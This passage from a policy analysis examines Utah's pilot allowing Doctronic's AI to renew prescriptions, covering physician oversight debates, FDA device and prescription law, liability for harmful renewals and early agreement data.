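His most interesting suggestion was that pharmacists should have at least as much authority to renew prescriptions as the AI. A pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of a patient who wants more lisinopril, which Doctronic's AI cannot do. This change would deal with much of the access problem while keeping a licensed person in charge. It would be less convenient than the AI at midnight or for someone far from a pharmacy, and pharmacists are busy too.

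### AI preparation with a physician's signature

A middle position is to let the AI do the preparatory work and have a physician approve each renewal. The American College of Physicians (ACP, 2026), which represents internal medicine physicians, takes roughly this view in a letter to the board dated June 25. It accepts that AI may help with routine administrative work and more timely care, but objects to renewals without "contemporaneous physician review", meaning review when the decision is made rather than afterwards. Whyte similarly sees AI as a tool for administration and decision support, provided that physicians remain responsible for clinical decisions.

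Public Citizen also wants a clinician to review each case. It complains in *Utah Pilot Program for Medication Renewals with AI Perverts Medical Practice* that the programme's description blurs the difference between an AI following protocols and a doctor reviewing a request.

The ACP wants the board to oppose autonomous renewals until there is clear, independently validated evidence that they are safe, effective and equitable, with appropriate physician oversight still in place. It asks for peer-reviewed studies of representative patients in real clinical settings. A high rate of agreement between the AI and physicians would not be enough alone. The studies should also check for important problems the AI misses, wrongful approvals and denials, and worse results for groups the health system has served badly.

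The ACP warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's recommendation too much. This warning also counts against the arrangement the ACP prefers, in which a physician approves renewals that an AI has already recommended. A physician with a long queue of renewals risks the same bias, and their signature is valuable only if they have the time and information to disagree.

The middle position would also inconvenience patients less than supporters might suppose. In January, when the agreement required a physician to approve every renewal in advance, Pavelle told Nolan that the whole process almost always takes less than 30 minutes. If he was right, patients can get quick renewals with a physician's approval, at least while the service is small. Deseret News reports that Doctronic has about 20 doctors available if problems arise.

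Physician reviews would become a larger burden if the service grew to the tens of thousands of patients that Doctronic said it could serve in its first year. Someone would have to pay for the reviews, and the physicians doing them would have less time to see other patients. Supporters who cite the shortage of doctors therefore have a much stronger reason to want the later phases than those who cite only patients' convenience.

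Eric Bressman, the University of Pennsylvania physician who compared the permission to a medical licence, also does not oppose AI prescribing. He told Perrone that the AI should meet rigorous standards, as doctors do, and that Utah should have demanded data on renewals before the service began. The state can answer that Phase One exists to collect such data while physicians catch mistakes. But Doctronic could probably have collected much of it without special permission if licensed physicians had taken full responsibility for renewals drafted by its AI.

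### The state's refusal to suspend the pilot

The state replied one day after the date on the board's letter. The directors of the Division and the Office refused to suspend the pilot because it was still in Phase One, with a licensed physician reviewing every decision. They wrote that it was therefore "already operating safely at the standard of care". They also pointed to the AI's interview, its escalation rules and the periodic visits to a clinician. Doctronic made a similar point about physician oversight in a statement quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI prescribing*.

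This was a good reason not to suspend the pilot in April. Suspension would have stopped data collection and inconvenienced patients, while removing a risk that physician review had already reduced. The board's letter did not mention that review or explain why it was inadequate.

But the state's reason applies only to Phase One. If the service is safe because a physician checks every renewal, that is no evidence that it will be safe once physicians stop checking every renewal. The directors invited the board to examine the pilot's results with them as the results came in, which postpones answering the board's main objection. The pilot was still in Phase One in August, according to Fierce Healthcare, so the state could still give the same answer.

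### Where the sides part

The two sides disagree about whether the AI's interview counts as a reassessment. The state says the interview mirrors a clinician's decision-making, while the board says overseeing refills is a task for licensed practitioners. Evidence of what physicians discover when they question the same patients could narrow this disagreement, but it could not settle it for anyone who thinks a licensed person must make the judgment however well the software performs.

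Supporters compare the AI with a rushed approval or a patient going without medicine, while opponents compare it with a physician who knows the patient and reviews the request carefully. Each comparison fits some patients. Someone in a remote county with no doctor has more to gain from the AI, and less to lose, than someone whose physician would have noticed a problem.

The state is willing to use the pilot's own results to decide when physicians can step back, while the ACP wants independent studies first. Perrone reports that Doctronic plans to publish peer-reviewed studies later in 2026. These could meet part of the ACP's demand, but the company's own studies would not be independent.

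The last disagreement is about responsibility. The Office considers it enough that a licensed physician's name is on every renewal and that the company has insurance or can cover claims itself. The AMA and the ACP want a physician to be responsible for the decision itself, which is difficult if the physician first sees it after the patient has started taking the tablets.

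## Whether federal law leaves room for a state waiver

Utah can suspend its own licensing rules, but under the US Constitution, federal law prevails when it conflicts with state law. Neither the Office nor the legislature could therefore exempt Doctronic from the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (the federal Act), which governs medicines and medical devices. A state licence to sell cannabis has the same limit, because it protects the shop from state enforcement but does not change federal drug law.

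Under section 4(D) of the agreement that the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy posted, Doctronic remains "subject to all Federal, State and local laws" except where the agreement expressly changes or suspends them. Schedule A does not waive any federal law, although the clause, read alone, might suggest that the parties could. Section 6(D) makes Doctronic responsible for obtaining any federal permits it needs and showing them to the Office on request.

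Federal law creates two problems for the pilot. Doctronic's AI may be a medical device that needs review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and federal drug law requires a prescription from a licensed practitioner.

### Whether the AI is a medical device

Section 201(h) of the federal Act defines a device as an instrument, machine or "similar or related article" intended to diagnose a disease or other condition, to affect the structure or function of the body, or to help in the "cure, mitigation, treatment, or prevention of disease". The definition excludes some kinds of software. It also excludes products that work mainly through chemical action in the body, which are usually drugs. A company needs the FDA's authorisation before marketing a device, unless the device belongs to an exempt low-risk category.

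The FDA judges a product's purpose largely by what its maker says about it, and Doctronic wrote in its proposal that the AI will "perform the prescription renewal function currently performed by physicians". Deciding whether someone with high blood pressure should stay on lisinopril is part of treating high blood pressure, so the AI meets the definition unless one of the software exclusions applies.

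Congress created those exclusions in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. One covers software for the administrative support of a health care facility, such as billing and scheduling. Doctronic describes refills as "repetitive administrative tasks" in its proposal, but an interview about side effects and drug interactions is clinical work, and the company also promises a medical assessment that mirrors a physician's decision-making.

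The more relevant exclusion is for clinical decision support, which is software that helps a health professional decide what to do. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that the statute sets four conditions for this exclusion. Doctronic's AI would have to meet all of them.

| Condition | Phase One | Phases Two and Three |
|---|---|---|
| **The software does not analyse medical images, or signals from tests and monitors** | Met, since a photograph of a pill bottle is not a medical image | Met |
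| **It displays or analyses medical information** | Probably met | Probably met |
| **It supports a health professional or gives them recommendations** | Arguably met, since a physician considers the AI's recommendation | Not met, since the AI's decision goes straight to the pharmacy |
| **The professional can review the basis for a recommendation and need not rely primarily on it** | Depends on what the physician sees and how much time they have | Not met, since the physician sees the case afterwards, if at all |

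The pharmacist is also a health professional and might notice a problem, but receives an order to fill rather than a recommendation. The agreement also does not require Doctronic to show the pharmacist the AI's reasoning.

The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions on January 6, 2026, the same day that Utah announced the pilot. According to FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026), software still fails the third condition if it gives "a specific preventive, diagnostic or treatment output or directive". The FDA dropped a passage from the 2022 guidance that treated software as a device if it gave the user one selected answer instead of a list of options. The agency now intends not to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate, as long as the software meets all the other conditions.

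The change could help Doctronic in Phase One, when the AI gives a physician a single recommendation to renew. It does not help in the later phases, because no professional receives the recommendation before the pharmacy receives the renewal. Even Phase One is uncertain, because Doctronic's AI interviews the patient, and FDA notes in its summary of the guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), that its device policies continue to apply to device software intended for patients.

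Most of the outside experts who have written about this think the AI is a device. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, argues in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026) that the pilot's use of AI meets the definition of a device according to the FDA's own guidance. Sara Gerke, Ravi Parikh and Glenn Cohen conclude in a New England Journal of Medicine article, quoted by Public Citizen, that the AI "should probably be considered a device".

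After interviewing over a dozen executives, legal scholars and policy experts, Aguilar (2026) found the question much less clear-cut than Doctronic suggests. He wrote in *AI doctors are coming. Should FDA make sure they're safe?*, a newsletter from the health news site STAT, that the company may be "planning to market a medical device without authorization". The word "planning" is fair because physicians were still approving every renewal at the time.

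The cautious view is right for Phase One, where Doctronic has a respectable argument that its AI is excluded from the definition of a device. From Phase Two onwards, the AI is very probably a device, because the exclusion requires a professional to make the decision and the later phases remove that professional.

A pilot might still have been possible, because federal law has its own way to test an unauthorised device on patients, the investigational device exemption. The exemption would have suited a project whose stated purpose is to collect data. It requires approval from an ethics committee and, in most cases, patients' informed consent.

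### The "doctor, not device" argument

Aguilar reports that Doctronic considers renewing a prescription to be the practice of medicine and therefore exempt from FDA authority. According to Bressman, Utah takes the same view, arguing that prescribing falls under licensing laws, which are a state responsibility.

In the Utah Department of Commerce announcement, Senator Cullimore explained that his slogan "doctor, not device" means automation should support people, not replace them. Pennic (2026), in *Utah Becomes First State to Approve AI System for Prescription Renewals*, also took it as reassurance about human judgment. As a legal argument, the slogan would mean that the AI is doing a doctor's job, so the state that oversees doctors should oversee the AI.

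This argument has some merit. States, not the FDA, have always decided who is competent to practise medicine. Bressman, who thinks the pilot unwise, agrees that a model able to interpret laboratory results, set doses and counsel patients is more like a practitioner than a pacemaker. He would prefer to license such systems, with national standards and continuing supervision. The federal Act also protects a practitioner's authority to prescribe or use a device for a patient without interference from the FDA.

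However, that protection covers only devices that are already legally on the market. The FDA regulates a surgeon's instruments even though the surgeon is practising medicine. In 2018 it also authorised IDx-DR, software that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and gives a result without a clinician interpreting the image. Software can therefore do a doctor's work and still be subject to device law.

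The slogan's two meanings also conflict. An AI that supports a doctor is a tool that may need review under device law, but one that takes the doctor's place needs a licence, which Utah has not given it.

The FDA seems to think that an AI can be evaluated like a doctor and still be regulated as a device. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* quotes an August 2026 discussion paper in which the agency considers testing generative AI for competence in a way "inspired, at a high level, by how human clinicians are evaluated and credentialed". The tests would still take place under device law. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers doubt the agency has authority over devices that can do a doctor's job. A court might therefore accept some version of Doctronic's argument, but it would be risky for the company to count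 on that.

### Who issues the prescription

The second problem, which FDA authorisation would not solve, is that section 503(b) of the federal Act lets a pharmacist dispense a prescription drug only on the order of "a practitioner licensed by law to administer such drug", or as a refill that the prescriber has authorised. Dispensing it any other way counts as misbranding, even if the label is accurate. Misbranding is a federal crime, and prosecutors do not have to prove intent for the basic offence. Gerke, Parikh and Cohen ask whether AI prescribing falls under this rule, according to the University of Illinois College of Law's *Is Utah’s first-in-the-nation pilot program allowing AI to renew prescriptions legal*.

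The rule affects lisinopril, sertraline and apixaban, but not the over-the-counter products on the formulary. Doctronic cannot rely on the provision for refills either, because its patients need a renewal when the refills their own doctor authorised are no longer available.

The federal Act leaves the licensing of practitioners to the states, so a state could in theory license a piece of software and argue that it was "licensed by law". It is unclear whether a federal court would accept a practitioner that is not a person, and Utah has not tested this. The state's pharmacy law still defines a practitioner as an individual, and the Office says its agreements do not license AI companies to practise a profession. Permission to authorise renewals for 12 months is also not obviously a licence to administer drugs, so the AI almost certainly does not qualify as a practitioner under the Act.

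The pilot's use of a named prescriber in Phase One is legally well supported because a licensed physician approves each renewal in advance. The software's role in preparing the order matters little, since nurses and office staff have long drafted prescriptions for doctors to sign.

From Phase Two, the physician named on a renewal may not have heard of the patient when the pharmacist fills it. Doctronic's best argument is that physicians already sign standing orders under which pharmacists give flu vaccines to people the physicians will never meet. The Office describes the pilot in similar terms, saying that a practitioner may issue orders through a protocol that physicians set for the AI.

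The comparison is imperfect because, with a standing order, a licensed person usually checks that the patient fits it. The agreement's wording also weakens the comparison, since it permits the company to authorise renewals and protects clinicians who contribute only their name. Federal prosecutors have brought misbranding cases over internet pharmacies whose doctors approved orders based on online questionnaires. Some courts have read "prescription" to mean a genuine order for a real patient, following some kind of examination or consultation by a doctor. Doctronic's service is far more respectable than those businesses because it verifies that another clinician prescribed the drug and excludes controlled substances. But Doctronic would not have a good answer if a court asked which doctor had decided that a particular patient should keep taking a drug.

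As the agreement stands, renewals in Phases Two and Three may well fail the federal test. Doctronic could improve its position by having its physicians adopt a written protocol for each drug and accept responsibility for every renewal issued under it. Pharmacists have as much reason to want this as the company does, because the misbranding rule applies to dispensing and Utah's promises do not bind federal prosecutors.

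### What the FDA has said about Utah

Bressman wrote in April 2026 that the FDA had not commented publicly on the pilot. Doctronic said it had not communicated with the agency either, though Bressman added that this might soon change. In July, Doctronic's executives would not tell Perrone whether they had sought the FDA's permission. "We try not to get too deep into the weeds on the regulatory side," said Adam Oskowitz, the company's co-founder.

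Perrone reported for the Associated Press that the FDA had indicated a hands-off approach, at least under the current administration. An FDA spokesperson told him that the agency had not authorised any AI chatbots but was committed to encouraging innovation while keeping safety central to its decisions. The quoted statement does not mention Utah or Doctronic.

The radio station KUER published the Associated Press story *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) with an introduction saying that the FDA "has signaled it doesn't plan to intervene". This is a reasonable inference from months of inaction, but the spokesperson said nothing that definite.

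Even a firm decision by the FDA not to intervene would not make the pilot lawful. Agencies leave violations alone for reasons such as staff shortages, more urgent cases and political preference. The FDA has not published a finding that Doctronic's AI is exempt or a promise not to act against it. A later administration could take a different view, and federal prosecutors generally have five years to bring charges, so a renewal issued in 2026 could still lead to charges in 2030.

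In practice, though, the FDA's inaction protects Doctronic well. Private citizens cannot sue to enforce the federal Act. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), a case about drugs used for executions, the Supreme Court held that courts generally may not review the FDA's refusal to take enforcement action. In a passage quoted by Public Citizen, Gerke, Parikh and Cohen write, "If the FDA doesn't initiate action against Doctronic, however, nothing will happen." They warn that this would leave clinicians and patients without assurances of safety.

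Since July, the FDA has started work on a policy for generative AI. FDA (2026) announced a discussion paper on August 18 and asked for comments on how to assess generative AI devices before and after they reach the market. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* (2026) explains that the agency would base its requirements on how much a device's output matters clinically and how independently the device acts. Doctronic's AI would rank high on independence by Phase Three. The clinical importance of its output would vary by drug, from trivial for vitamin C to serious for a blood thinner.

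The paper has no legal force, and *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) points out that it is not even draft guidance. It consists largely of background and 26 questions, some about AI agents. Comments closed on October 19, and *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the agency received hundreds. According to MedTech Dive, no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way, so Doctronic would be entering an approval process that nobody has completed. The company can fairly complain about that, but the paper also suggests that the FDA is still working out how to regulate such products and has not concluded that they are for the states to regulate.

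### Action in Congress and the White House

The *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (H.R. 238), a bill in Congress, would amend the federal Act so that AI can count as a practitioner eligible to prescribe drugs. The AI would need authority from the state involved and approval, clearance or authorisation from the FDA. PolicySoup's *H.R. 238 (119th) Bill Overview* specifies that the state must grant this authority by statute and lists the acceptable FDA routes, which include emergency authorisation.

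The bill would not cover the pilot in its present form, because Doctronic has no known FDA authorisation. It is also debatable whether an agreement with a state office counts as authority under a statute. Although the bill favours AI prescribing, its sponsors evidently expected both the federal and state governments to have a say. Utah and Doctronic have gone ahead with only the state's agreement.

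Bressman takes the bill as a sign that the law is at least unsettled until Congress passes it. This is fair, but an unpassed bill is weak evidence of what existing law means. The bill's official purpose is to "clarify" that AI can qualify, so a supporter of Doctronic could argue that it would only confirm existing law. The second condition makes that hard to believe, because the current prescription rule contains nothing about FDA review of the prescriber.

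The bill is unlikely to pass. Its sponsor introduced it on January 7, 2025, and the House sent it to the Committee on Energy and Commerce, where it has stayed. It will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027. If Congress did pass something similar, section 4(D) of the agreement would let the Office require the parties to renegotiate any terms the new law made unenforceable. If they could not agree, the agreement would end as of the day the law took effect.

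The White House has been more concerned with state laws that restrict AI. On December 11, 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14365, which directs the Justice Department and other agencies to look for state AI laws that conflict with a light national approach. The agencies may sue states or use federal funding to pressure them. Sheppard Mullin notes that the order leaves intact the states' power over medical practice. The firm thinks the administration may see the pilot as consistent with its policy, although Utah's reporting duties and other conditions could draw scrutiny if federal standards later diverge.

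The pilot is an unlikely target because it relaxes state rules for an AI product. The House drew a similar distinction in 2025 when it passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws but exempted laws that remove legal obstacles to AI. The Senate then removed the ban by a vote of 99 to 1. The executive order may make the FDA less inclined to act against Doctronic, but neither a president nor Utah can waive the federal Act.

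## Who answers for a harmful renewal

Patients can sue over an injury, though not to enforce federal drug law. Suppose the pilot has reached Phase Three, and Ben, a 66-year-old in Moab, asks Doctronic to renew the naproxen he takes for arthritis. He has developed a stomach ulcer since his last prescription, and naproxen can make ulcers bleed. The AI approves another 90 days, and no physician reviews the case. Three weeks later, Ben is in the hospital with severe bleeding.

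Who is responsible depends largely on what Ben told the AI. Perhaps he mentioned that his stools had turned black, a common sign of bleeding in the stomach, and the AI renewed the drug anyway. Or perhaps a hospital had diagnosed the ulcer in the spring, but Ben did not realise that it mattered and told the AI that nothing had changed.

Ben has a much better case if he mentioned the symptom. If he left out the diagnosis, Utah's comparative-fault rules could reduce his compensation, and he would get nothing if he was at least half to blame. Under the same rules, each defendant pays only for its own share of the fault, so each has a reason to blame the others.

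### Claims against Doctronic

The agreement leaves Ben's right to sue intact. Anyone the AI harms keeps every legal remedy they already had, under sections 4(D) and 6(B)(3) of the text that the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy posted. The state, apart from the Division, also keeps its remedies. If Medicaid paid Ben's hospital bill, for example, Utah could try to recover the money from Doctronic. These clauses create no new claims.

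Section 6(B)(2) makes Doctronic "fully responsible" for the monitoring, operation and maintenance of its activities under the pilot. Doctronic made this promise to two state agencies, and Ben is not a party to the contract. A court probably would not let him sue Doctronic for breaking the promise, but he could cite it as evidence that the company had accepted a duty to monitor its AI.

To win a malpractice claim, Ben would have to prove that a health professional owed him a duty, fell below the standard of a competent practitioner in the same field, and injured him as a result. An AI fits this test badly because it has no licence and no profession whose standards it should meet. A court could compare it with a careful physician or with a hurried one clearing a queue of renewals. That choice could decide the case if Ben told the AI that nothing had changed, but it would hardly matter if he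 reported black stools, because either physician should have stopped the drug.

Normally the doctor who signs a prescription is responsible for any problems it causes. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, says in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that it is unclear whether the company behind an AI has the same responsibility. She says the courts have not worked this out "mostly because they have not been asked to yet".

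Ordinary negligence is probably Ben's best claim against Doctronic, since it would not require treating the AI as a doctor. He could argue that the company set its escalation thresholds too loosely, tested the system too little or ignored earlier mistakes. The log of the AI's decisions would be the main evidence, and a legal claim would let his lawyers demand it. Doctronic could reply that it had followed a state-approved workflow. That would help show reasonable care, but it should not be a complete defence, because the agreement does not change anyone's remedies.

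Product liability concerns the software itself. Ben would have to show that the AI was a product, that a defect made it unreasonably dangerous, and that the defect injured him. One wrong renewal does not prove a defect, because even a well-designed system makes some mistakes. He would need to identify a design flaw, such as a tendency to overlook a reported symptom, and would probably have to show that a safer design was feasible.

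It is also uncertain whether software that makes a medical decision is a product or a service. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida held that a chatbot could be a product for claims about defective design, despite the disclaimers in the company's terms of service. *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* (Etkin and Joralemon, 2026) notes that the case settled before an appeals court could review it. Ben could cite the decision, but it does not bind Utah's courts.

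Under the learned intermediary doctrine, a drug maker can usually meet its duty to warn patients by warning the prescribing clinician. An AI developer might claim the same protection if its software only advises a physician. Etkin and Joralemon argue that this protection is unavailable when an AI advises patients directly. They leave Utah's pilot aside as a separate case, but their reasoning seems to apply to Phase Three, because no prescriber considers the AI's decision before Ben gets his tablets.

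### The dispute over the terms of service

For the first months of the pilot, Doctronic's own terms were a further obstacle. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported in its May 6, 2026 memorandum that under those terms the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". The same section disclaimed any doctor–patient relationship and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. Six monthly renewals at the $4 price Dinsmore reported would cost $24, so Ben could have recovered at most $200 for his hospital stay.

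The terms might not have been enforceable. Courts often reject malpractice waivers, and in 1990 a New York appeals court refused to enforce one from a dental clinic. But even an unenforceable waiver can discourage patients from suing or looking for a lawyer.

The Office objected because Doctronic was, in practice, "exercising the clinical judgment that gives rise to malpractice exposure". The objection was right, but it came late. The service had probably been running since December, and the article republished by Stanford Law School had pointed out in March that the terms disclaimed liability. The Office should have read the terms before launch, when it could have required Doctronic to change them as a condition of the agreement.

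Doctronic has since rewritten them. The version of Doctronic's *Terms of Service* online in late November 2026 meets most of the Office's requests.

| | Terms the Office reviewed | What the Office proposed | Terms in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Malpractice** | The company "cannot be held liable" | Delete the waiver and do not replace it | Deleted |
| **Doctor–patient relationship** | None | Delete the denial for renewals | The patient has a relationship with the named prescriber |
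| **Limit on damages** | $200 or six months of fees | Do not apply it to renewals | Replaced, for renewals, by the limits of the relevant insurance |
| **Related disclaimers** | Applied to the service generally | Revise them in a similar way | Mostly confined to the free chatbot |

The related disclaimers prohibited users from relying on the AI's output without prompt review by a physician. In Phase Three, every patient whose renewal the AI approved alone would have broken that rule by using the service as intended. The wording probably dates from when Doctronic offered only general information. In March 2024, Doctronic (2024) told users that its chatbot was "frequently incorrect" and barred anyone without a primary care physician from using it, which would have excluded many of the people the pilot is meant to help.

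Doctronic had drafted most of the changes by June 27, when an earlier revision of its *Terms of Service* was already online. The Office wanted to add its requirements to the agreement as well. That would be worth doing because Doctronic reserves the right to change its terms.

The new terms still limit Ben's legal options. He must go to arbitration unless he opted out in writing within 30 days of registering or accepting the terms, which few patients will do. A single arbitrator, not a jury, would decide his claim, and he could not join a class action. He could use a small claims court, but the most it can award would probably be too low for a serious injury. The terms also exclude punitive and "consequential" damages where the law allows.

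The Office's memorandum did not ask Doctronic to drop arbitration. The agreement's promise to preserve remedies does not free patients from arbitration either, since it prevents only the agreement itself from taking remedies away. If Ben died, his family might be able to sue in court, because the Utah Supreme Court held in *Bybee v. Abdulla* (2008) that a patient's arbitration agreement with a doctor did not bind the patient's heirs in a wrongful-death case.

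### Insurance for the AI

Doctronic officials told Medical Economics (2026) that the company's malpractice insurance explicitly covers the AI, and Fortune (2026) reported the company's claim that the policy holds the AI to the same legal standard as a doctor. An insurer's choice of standard does not bind a court, but the insurance matters a great deal to someone like Ben, because a young company may be unable to pay a large award.

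The signed agreement requires Doctronic to have adequate financial resources, but the Office does not insist on insurance.

The size of the policy now matters even more because it caps Doctronic's liability. The terms do not give the amount, so Ben could not tell from them how much he might recover. The cap applies to the company's "aggregate" liability, which most naturally means everything it owes one patient, but Doctronic could argue that it means everything it owes all patients together. If Doctronic won that argument and one flaw in the AI injured 50 people, they might have to share a single sum. Even if it lost, the insurance money could run out, because malpractice policies usually have a yearly maximum.

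The Office could solve much of this by setting and publishing a minimum amount of insurance coverage. It should also require the coverage to continue after the pilot ends, because many malpractice policies pay only for claims made while the policy is in force.

### The named prescriber

The physician named on Ben's renewal may never have heard of him. Under Doctronic's new terms, the two have a physician–patient relationship "whether or not that physician reviews an individual renewal". That relationship creates the duty of care Ben needs for a malpractice claim. The agreement protects the physician from discipline by the Division but not from a lawsuit.

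Ben would find it harder to prove that the physician did something wrong, because the physician made no decision about him. He could argue that a competent doctor would not lend their authority to an AI without checking how it handles signs of bleeding. The physician would answer that the state had approved a system in which doctors review only 5 to 10% of renewals. There is no settled standard for supervising an AI this way, so expert witnesses could reasonably disagree.

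The terms also describe each renewal as "the practice of medicine by that physician". This helps Ben's case against the physician, but it also lets Doctronic argue that any malpractice was the physician's. In July, Doctronic advertised the Utah service on its website above a notice that its AI "does not practice medicine". Doctronic's position is coherent only if the physician is practising medicine, which is hard to believe of someone who contributed only a name.

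The insurance-based cap limits the liability of "the Company", meaning Doctronic, Inc. As worded, it does not protect the physician or the affiliated medical group that provides Doctronic's doctors. A physician could therefore owe more than the company whose AI made the decision. Physicians considering becoming named prescribers may want to check whether their malpractice policy covers renewals they have not read.

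The new wording may help Doctronic under federal law, because it describes the AI as authorising renewals under the physician's protocol, much like a standing order. This helps only if Doctronic's physicians have adopted such protocols.

### The pharmacist

Ben's claim against the pharmacist depends on what the pharmacy knew. If he had picked up his ulcer medication at the same pharmacy, the pharmacist's check of his record might have revealed the danger. The pharmacist would also have known that the renewal came from an AI and could have referred it to a Doctronic physician. If the pharmacy's records showed nothing unusual, Ben would have little basis for a claim against the pharmacist.

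Utah's courts have generally protected pharmacists who fill a prescription correctly. In *Schaerrer v. Stewart's Plaza Pharmacy* (2003), the state Supreme Court held that a pharmacist did not have to warn a customer about a drug's general risks, partly because patients can get such drugs only through a physician's prescription. That reason is weaker when no physician has considered the renewal. A court could expect more of pharmacists in Phase Three, though it would be unfair to make them the main safeguard for a system they did not design.

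### The state

Ben would probably recover nothing from Utah. Under the 2024 Act, the state is not responsible for losses from a company's participation. Utah's general immunity law also protects the state from most claims over its decisions to grant or withdraw licences and similar approvals.

Under section 8 of the agreement, Doctronic must hold the Office, the Division and their staff harmless from claims and expenses arising from its work under the pilot. If Ben sued the Office, the Office could ask Doctronic to pay its legal fees. This protects taxpayers but does not compensate Ben. The protection also depends on Doctronic's finances, and if many patients were injured, the company might be unable to pay both them and the state.

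States do not normally insure the activities they permit. Utah does not pay when a licensed surgeon makes a mistake. But it usually requires the surgeon to meet professional standards, and here it has relaxed such standards to run an experiment. That is a good reason to make sure someone else can pay if a renewal harms a patient.

### If a physician had reviewed the renewal

Ben's case would be much more ordinary in Phase One, because a licensed physician would have approved the naproxen before Ben received it. Ben could ask whether a competent physician would have done the same with the information available. When a professional confirms an AI's recommendation, most legal experts still hold the professional responsible, according to *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* (2026). Doctronic could still be liable if its AI had not shown the physician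 Ben's symptoms.

Fear of lawsuits may not make these reviewers more willing to overrule the AI. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) cites US experiments in which lay jurors were more likely to hold physicians liable for rejecting an AI's advice. Refusing a renewal also delays a patient's medicine, and a reviewer who agrees with the AI can point to its recommendation if something goes wrong.

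Perrone reported in July that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. Phase Two, with its later reviews, would come first. Suppose that ten days after the renewal, a reviewer noticed Ben's black stools, but nobody called him before the bleeding started on day 21. He would have a strong malpractice claim, because a physician had recognised the danger in time to warn him. The signed agreement does not specify who should call the patient.

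## What the pilot's first results show about safety

The published results are mildly encouraging. Reviewing physicians agreed with most of the AI's recommendations, and about three months into the service nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the Office. But a physician checked every renewal during this period, so the results are better evidence about the AI with physician review than about the AI alone. The other main evidence is a study of a different kind of care, which Doctronic carried out before the agreement.

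### The study of urgent-care visits

In March 2025, Doctronic's AI and human clinicians assessed the same 500 urgent-care patients. *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor* (Hayat, Kudrautsau et al., 2025) reports that the AI's first-choice diagnosis matched the clinician's in 405 cases (81%) and that their treatment plans were compatible in 496 (99.2%). All eight authors, including Doctronic's founders, Pavelle and Oskowitz, own shares in the company.

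Doctronic gave Utah's regulators the 99.2% figure, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review. Axios reports that the Department of Commerce later said the AI's prescription recommendations had matched doctors' in more than 99% of cases. The department probably meant this study. If so, it described the study wrongly, because the study did not test prescription renewals.

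Each patient first had a text conversation with the AI, which wrote up the history, at least four possible diagnoses and a plan. The clinician received these notes before seeing the patient by video. A language model from OpenAI then compared the AI's notes with the clinician's. Reading the AI's opinion first may have made the clinicians more likely to agree with it, as Hayat and colleagues acknowledge. In all four sample cases they print, the clinician's history begins with "See intake", which apparently refers the reader back to the AI's notes.

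The test for compatible treatment was also fairly loose. In one sample case, the AI assessed a woman's sore throat as probably viral and suggested an antibiotic only if a test confirmed strep. The clinician learned that the woman's daughter had just been diagnosed with strep and decided to treat the woman for it. The language model classified the two plans as matching. Its average score for the overall similarity of each pair of notes was 6.1 out of 10.

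A stricter test can produce a much lower agreement rate even if the AI is no worse. Hayat and colleagues cite a study of another company's system at Cedars-Sinai, in which the AI and the clinicians agreed in only 56.8% of 461 visits, but expert reviewers rated the AI's recommendations as optimal more often than the clinicians'.

In Doctronic's study, a physician reviewed 97 cases in which the first-choice diagnoses seemed to differ (405 matches out of 500 should leave 95, so one of the figures is slightly off). The physician preferred the AI's reasoning in 35 cases and the clinician's in nine. In the rest, the diagnoses were the same or the notes were inconclusive. This result favors the AI, but the physician could easily tell which notes the AI had written.

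Doctronic's study of urgent care patients is weak evidence about renewals. The patients had a median age of 39, and their most common conditions were sinusitis, flu and bronchitis. Someone renewing lisinopril already has a diagnosis and a drug, so the AI has to check whether anything has changed. The study did not measure how well it does this, nor did it test the software that reads pill bottles, the search of pharmacy records or the rules for escalation. The study has some relevance because about half the patients had at least two chronic conditions, but it did not score the AI's handling of the drugs they already took.

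The sample notes are more informative on this point than the headline figures. In two of the four cases, the clinician learned something about the patient's medicines that the AI's notes had left out:

- The AI recorded that a man with acid reflux was taking a stomach-acid drug and had not recently changed it. The clinician found that he took his omeprazole only when he felt he needed it, and told him to take it every day.
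- The AI recorded no recent changes in the medicines of a woman with a sore throat. The clinician found that she had taken an antibiotic the week before, which can cause thrush, the condition she turned out to have.

The authors chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases do not show how often the AI misses this kind of information. But renewals depend on it, and omeprazole is on Doctronic's formulary.

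Hayat and colleagues conclude that the AI can assess urgent-care patients "autonomously and safely", which goes further than their evidence. In their limitations section, they more carefully describe the findings as showing agreement, not accuracy. They also recommend testing clinicians who have not seen the AI's notes and following up patients afterwards, both of which would have been good ideas for the pilot.

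### The five-month results

In May 2026, the state released a data sheet on the pilot's first five months. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%, for reasons such as complications or the need for new laboratory work. The first physician to review the recommended renewals agreed with 91% of them. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result.

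Fierce Healthcare reports that a second physician reviewed the cases that the first had questioned. In 97% of the recommended renewals, at least one of the two physicians thought the renewal was appropriate.

The percentages have different denominators, so they are easier to follow as counts out of 100 requests.

| Outcome | Share | Per 100 requests |
|---|---|---|
| **AI recommends renewal** | 72% of requests | 72 |
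| First physician agrees | 91% of recommendations | About 66 |
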